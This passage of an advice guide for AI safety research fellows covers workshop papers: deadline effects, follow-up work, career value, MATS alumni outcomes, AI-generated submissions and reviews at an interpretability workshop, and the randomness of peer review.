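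Bianchi and colleagues' figures give little support to their suggestion that deadline pressure contributes to mistakes in AI papers. In papers from 2025, their checker found an average of 5.9 mistakes per paper at NeurIPS, 5.2 at ICLR and 5.5 at TMLR, a journal with no submission deadline. If deadlines caused most of the mistakes, TMLR papers should have had clearly fewer. But differences in length or subject could be hiding an effect, since a longer paper has more room for errors.

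Studies of patents suggest that hurry affects how people work more than what they conclude. *Deadlines, Workflows, Task Sorting, and Work Quality* reports that patent applications cluster at the ends of months and are of lower quality then, especially on measures of process. But these applications are also more complex, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman studied a 2011 change at the US patent office, which added incentives for faster average reviews to its examiners' two-week quotas. NBER's *Deadline Effects on Productivity* (2024) summarises their results: last-day completions fell by about half, and a surge of easily reversed rejections just before each deadline almost disappeared, but the examiners agreed with their European counterparts about as often as before.

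The best evidence from science itself is about researchers racing their rivals. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that biologists finished the most promising protein structures faster but less well, because more teams were competing for them. The effect was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. A workshop deadline doesn't create that kind of race, since a workshop can accept similar work from several teams. A fellow who hears that another group is about to publish the same result is at greater risk of rushing.

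### After submission

In the example, the workshop sends decisions by 29 September. Whether or not it accepts the paper, the fellows should meet soon afterwards to decide whether to extend the work or close the project. Otherwise the project can drag on for months while they keep meaning to improve the paper.

Turning a workshop paper into a full paper takes more than adding five pages. According to Lee, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2018 asked authors who had already published at a workshop to cite the earlier version, go into much greater depth and extend the results substantially. This is a good standard for conference papers too. The reviews help the team decide what to add. If a reviewer doubts the evidence, the team probably needs another experiment. If a reviewer misunderstood the claim, the team needs to rewrite the passage that explains it.

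The fellows could begin with the models and languages they cut in July. More ambitiously, Nanda suggests using what they have learned from the project to design a more decisive experiment than any they ran the first time. They might test the probe on a model that another group has trained to lie and that the fellows never used while developing their method.

If they aim at ICML 2027, whose abstracts are due on 14 January, they would start writing on 14 December under the same one-month rule. That leaves almost eleven weeks for experiments after the workshop's decision. The NeurIPS workshops end on 13 December, so conversations at the poster can improve the writing but will come too late to prompt a large new experiment.

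Closing the project makes sense when the remaining experiments would only repeat the finding on more models, when another group has already published a stronger version, or when the fellow has a better idea to work on. Before moving on, the authors should correct the errors reviewers found, post the final version, check that the code runs on a fresh machine, and release it with instructions. Nanda also recommends writing down what a formal paper usually leaves out, such as which steps were hard to get working and what the authors misunderstood for months. An appendix or a blog post is enough, and it could save the next team several weeks.

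## What a workshop paper does for a safety researcher's career

A researcher gets most of the career benefits of a workshop paper by finishing it, whether or not the workshop accepts it.

| Benefit | Does it need a finished paper? | Does it need acceptance? |
|---|---|---|
| Public work that others can read | Yes | No, because the authors can post a preprint |
| A line on a CV | Yes | Only if the line names a workshop |
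| Meeting researchers at the poster session | No | Only to present a poster |
| A mentor's reference | No, but finishing helps | No |
| A step towards a conference paper | Yes | No, because rejected authors get reviews too |

Acceptance can also come too late for the next application. MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 programme on 6 September 2026, eight days after the suggested submission date for NeurIPS workshops and more than three weeks before the workshops' decisions. An applicant who had met the workshop deadline could cite a finished paper but not an acceptance. MATS also asked for two referees and gave applicants for empirical research its own tests of research taste and coding.

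A mentor who has watched a fellow work for months can often say more about them than a workshop's reviewers can. To join the 2024 MATS extension, fellows needed their mentor's endorsement, independent funding and a good research plan, none of which required an accepted paper. A deadline still helps the mentor judge a fellow, because the mentor sees how the fellow responds when a result turns out to be wrong in the last week. A fellow who withdraws a paper because the main experiment failed a re-check has probably earned a better reference than one who submits it anyway.

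### Meeting people at the workshop

Safety researchers can be hard to find at a large conference. NeurIPS 2025 had 29,000 attendees, but a newcomer who presented a poster at its interpretability workshop guessed in *My trip to NeurIPS 2025* that about half a dozen posters in the main event were specifically about safety. The safety community was at the workshops and side events. The organisers of the interpretability workshop, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that it alone drew more than 600 people.

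The same newcomer was surprised by how much recruiting there was, although about half the companies in the exhibition hall were in finance. Many of the social events were already full. The newcomer's biggest mistake was arriving without a plan, so they advise scheduling one-to-one meetings. A fellow with a poster could write to five or six people the week before and invite them to see it.

None of this strictly requires a paper. *You should go to ML conferences* (Kulveit, 2024) recommends talking to authors at their posters because they usually know much more than they put in the paper, including what failed. In the comments, the researcher Leo Gao says that a huge proportion of a conference's value comes from meeting people and discussing research. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability, says that people can attend without a paper and regrets not having done so. Kulveit also suggested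 that the research group ACS might pay for someone's ticket and travel in exchange for summaries of relevant papers. Presenting a poster mainly makes conversations easier to start, since strangers walk up and ask about the work.

### What happened to MATS fellows

When MATS followed up with its 2024 extension fellows after about five months, 61% of the 18 who replied were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Three (17%) had no job. A third were doing independent research and 22% were pursuing PhDs, so people working on safety often weren't employed by a safety organisation.

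Most of the fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most advanced AI systems. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do this and succeeded. One person did get a technical job at such a lab, but not in safety. Roughly half the group had a peer-reviewed paper, so publishing evidently didn't lead quickly to the jobs they wanted. But five months is a short time to change careers, and some may have been hired later.

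The extension fellows came from a cohort of 63 that began in the winter of 2023–24. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that over 60% of that cohort named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment at the end of the main programme. Their mentors' assessments suggest that a paper wouldn't have been enough. Mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but that only 41% could get a job offer from a lab's safety team. A lack of engineering experience may explain part of the gap. In the survey at the end of the extension, most fellows worried about their technical readiness, and their concerns included job adverts that asked for three to five years of engineering experience.

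The latest figures cover far more people. MATS says 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In an earlier announcement, MATS said 80% of those who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. The figures cover different cohorts and define the work differently, so the lower number doesn't show that prospects have worsened. Safety work is also hard to define. *MATS alumni impact analysis* lists one person as working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful, but that person described the job as "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic.

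MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 responses. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to respond, and their opinions about what MATS did for them are not a controlled estimate of its effect.

None of these figures isolates the effect of a workshop paper. MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants for the winter 2023–24 cohort, so the fellows were already strong candidates. They then gained a mentor, a network and a paper within a few months. A project that goes well also tends to produce both a good paper and a warm reference, so their effects are hard to separate. A better test would compare the later careers of fellows whose papers narrowly got into a workshop with those of fellows whose papers narrowly missed. Their work would be of similar quality, so a lasting difference would be better evidence that acceptance matters.

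### How much publications count

A facilitator at BlueDot, an organisation that runs introductory AI safety courses, urges newcomers to treat publications as career capital. The facilitator argues that people do their best work alongside skilled and experienced colleagues, and that it is hard to join them without a track record. But the facilitator strongly advises against writing a first paper alone, estimating that a typical NeurIPS paper with four authors would take one person about six months of full-time work. A newcomer working alone is also likely to choose a problem that is unimportant or too hard. The facilitator instead recommends part-time team fellowships such as SPAR, which accepts about 20% of people who apply to three to five of its projects.

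In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda argues that safety researchers gain more from earning their colleagues' respect than from conference acceptances. But Nanda accepts that many readers are in a less fortunate position, and that first-author papers at top conferences could give them a meaningful boost, especially the first one or two.

Both advisers want newcomers to produce public work and recommend mentoring programmes. They differ mainly over who will judge that work. A fellow whose mentor knows the people hiring can rely on the mentor's opinion of the research. Someone applying from outside the field, with nobody to vouch for them, needs a conference's approval more.

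Public statements from hiring managers or PhD admissions committees about how much a workshop paper counts are hard to find. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, comes closest, calling a record of completing projects from start to finish the best evidence of research skill and papers a great way to show it. A workshop paper can supply that evidence. It does less to demonstrate engineering ability, and Nanda's team often turns down otherwise promising researchers for weak engineering. Releasing clean code with the paper would help a little.

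PhD committees may well care more about where a paper appeared, particularly if nobody on the committee works on safety. In that case, a main-conference paper would help more, and a workshop paper would be most useful as something to discuss with a potential supervisor. Applicants should include the word "workshop" on their CVs, because "NeurIPS 2026" alone implies the main conference, and an expert who looks up the paper will notice.

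### What acceptance signals now

A workshop acceptance on a CV gives readers less reason to be impressed than it did two years ago. The best evidence is *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), written by the workshop's programme chairs. The workshop received 143 submissions at ICML 2024, 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026, only seven months later. The field has grown quickly, but the chairs think the increase is probably also due to AI tools that make papers easier to produce. They often read an abstract three times and still couldn't work out what it claimed.

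In 2026 the workshop had room for about 200 posters, or a quarter of the submissions. The chairs didn't want to reject good papers for lack of space, so they accepted some as virtual posters. People may therefore see an acceptance rate of about 25%, which counts only the posters in the room, or a reported rate of 44%, which would mean about 350 papers and so must include virtual posters. An author with a virtual poster gets the same line on a CV as one who presented in Seoul, but misses the poster session.

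More people are also submitting alone. Single-author papers rose from 9% of submissions (about 13 papers) in 2024 to 24% (about 200) in 2026. Over the same period, the share of submissions whose first author had submitted more than one paper rose from 6% to 19%. One person was first author on six. The journal TMLR has had a similar problem, with single-author papers increasing 13-fold in a year. Under its new quotas, someone who submits only single-author papers can submit two a year, or four if they also review or edit for the journal.

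To estimate how much of the text was AI-generated, the chairs ran every submission and review through the detector Pangram. They split each paper into chunks and flagged those that scored above a threshold. Over 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop singled out as its best, had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged. The share of flagged text rose steadily from the spotlights to the rejected papers, and the workshop accepted heavily flagged papers much less often. Single-author papers contained more flagged text than average, as did papers by people who were first author on several.

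The chairs also desk-rejected 59 papers, turning them away before review. They used Pangram to flag suspicious abstracts and a separate check to flag invented references. A chair then examined each flagged paper, and they rejected only those with an incomprehensible abstract or egregiously fabricated citations. Since Pangram helped select these papers, their high Pangram scores are unsurprising.

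A detector like this measures writing style, so it can't show whether a model designed the experiments or whether the authors checked them. Someone who did all the research by hand may use AI to improve their English, while someone else may let an agent run the whole project and then write the paper themselves. Flagged papers may be rejected more often because careless authors leave more of the writing to AI, or because reviewers dislike how AI prose reads. Either way, a fellow would be wise to write the paper without pasting in generated prose.

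Almost all reviews read as human-written in 2024, but in 2026 Pangram flagged part of the text in half of them and all of it in 17%, though most reviews are too short for a precise score. Reviews that appeared AI-generated also gave higher scores to papers that appeared AI-generated. The chairs found 24 heavily flagged papers that had received both kinds of review, and the apparently AI-generated reviews gave them recommendation scores that averaged 1.38 points higher. This makes workshop reviews less reliable as outside opinions, so fellows should still recruit a couple of human readers themselves.

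### How much luck is involved

Even before AI-generated reviews, acceptance depended heavily on which reviewers a paper got. As programme chairs of NeurIPS 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues sent a random 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers analysed, or 23%. Accepting papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have produced disagreement on about 35%.

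When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. A rejected paper had only a 15% chance of acceptance by the other committee, partly because both committees rejected most papers. They agreed even less about which papers deserved a talk or a spotlight. One set of committees chose 29 of the duplicated papers and the other chose 25, with only three in common, so missing out on a spotlight means very little.

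These were main-conference papers. Workshop decisions could be more arbitrary, because workshops usually give authors no chance to correct a reviewer's misunderstanding. But many workshops also accept a larger share of submissions, so an accepted paper would be more likely to be accepted again if it were re-reviewed. Fellows also have reason not to rely on their own predictions, since the median author at NeurIPS 2021 expected about a 70% chance of acceptance, when the real rate was about 26%. It makes more sense to build a job application around the finished paper and treat acceptance as a bonus.

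### A paper with no human author

An AI system has also written a paper good enough for a workshop. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025) describes a system that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote three papers, which the team submitted to a workshop at ICLR 2025. The organisers had agreed to this and told reviewers that some submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, placing it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. It reported that a method for helping neural networks combine familiar elements in new ways didn't work, which suited a workshop about negative results. The team withdrew it after review, as planned, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it.

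The achievement was more modest than it sounds. The team's later paper, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), reports that the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The researchers picked the most promising outputs at each stage, although they didn't edit the papers. The other two papers weren't accepted. The team found inaccurate captions and a possible overlap between datasets in the successful one, and judged it not good enough for the main conference.

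But that was with the models of early 2025, and the team found that newer models wrote better papers, as scored by an automated reviewer that agreed with conference decisions about as often as human reviewers agree with each other. An employer therefore can't infer from a workshop acceptance alone that the applicant designed the experiments or understands them. The employer can find out in ten minutes by asking questions that a fellow who spent August re-running experiments will answer well, such as why they chose a particular baseline or which result nearly changed their conclusion.

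Arditi and colleagues want authors to take the same kind of responsibility before they submit, by knowing what is in any paper bearing their name and being able to defend it. When they asked for permission to publish heavily flagged abstracts as examples, nearly all the authors refused. The chairs suggest that workshops could reveal who wrote every submission after review, including the rejected ones, as ICLR already does. If workshops do this, rejection will no longer be private, and a fellow who submits a weak paper just to meet a deadline may have to explain it to a future employer.
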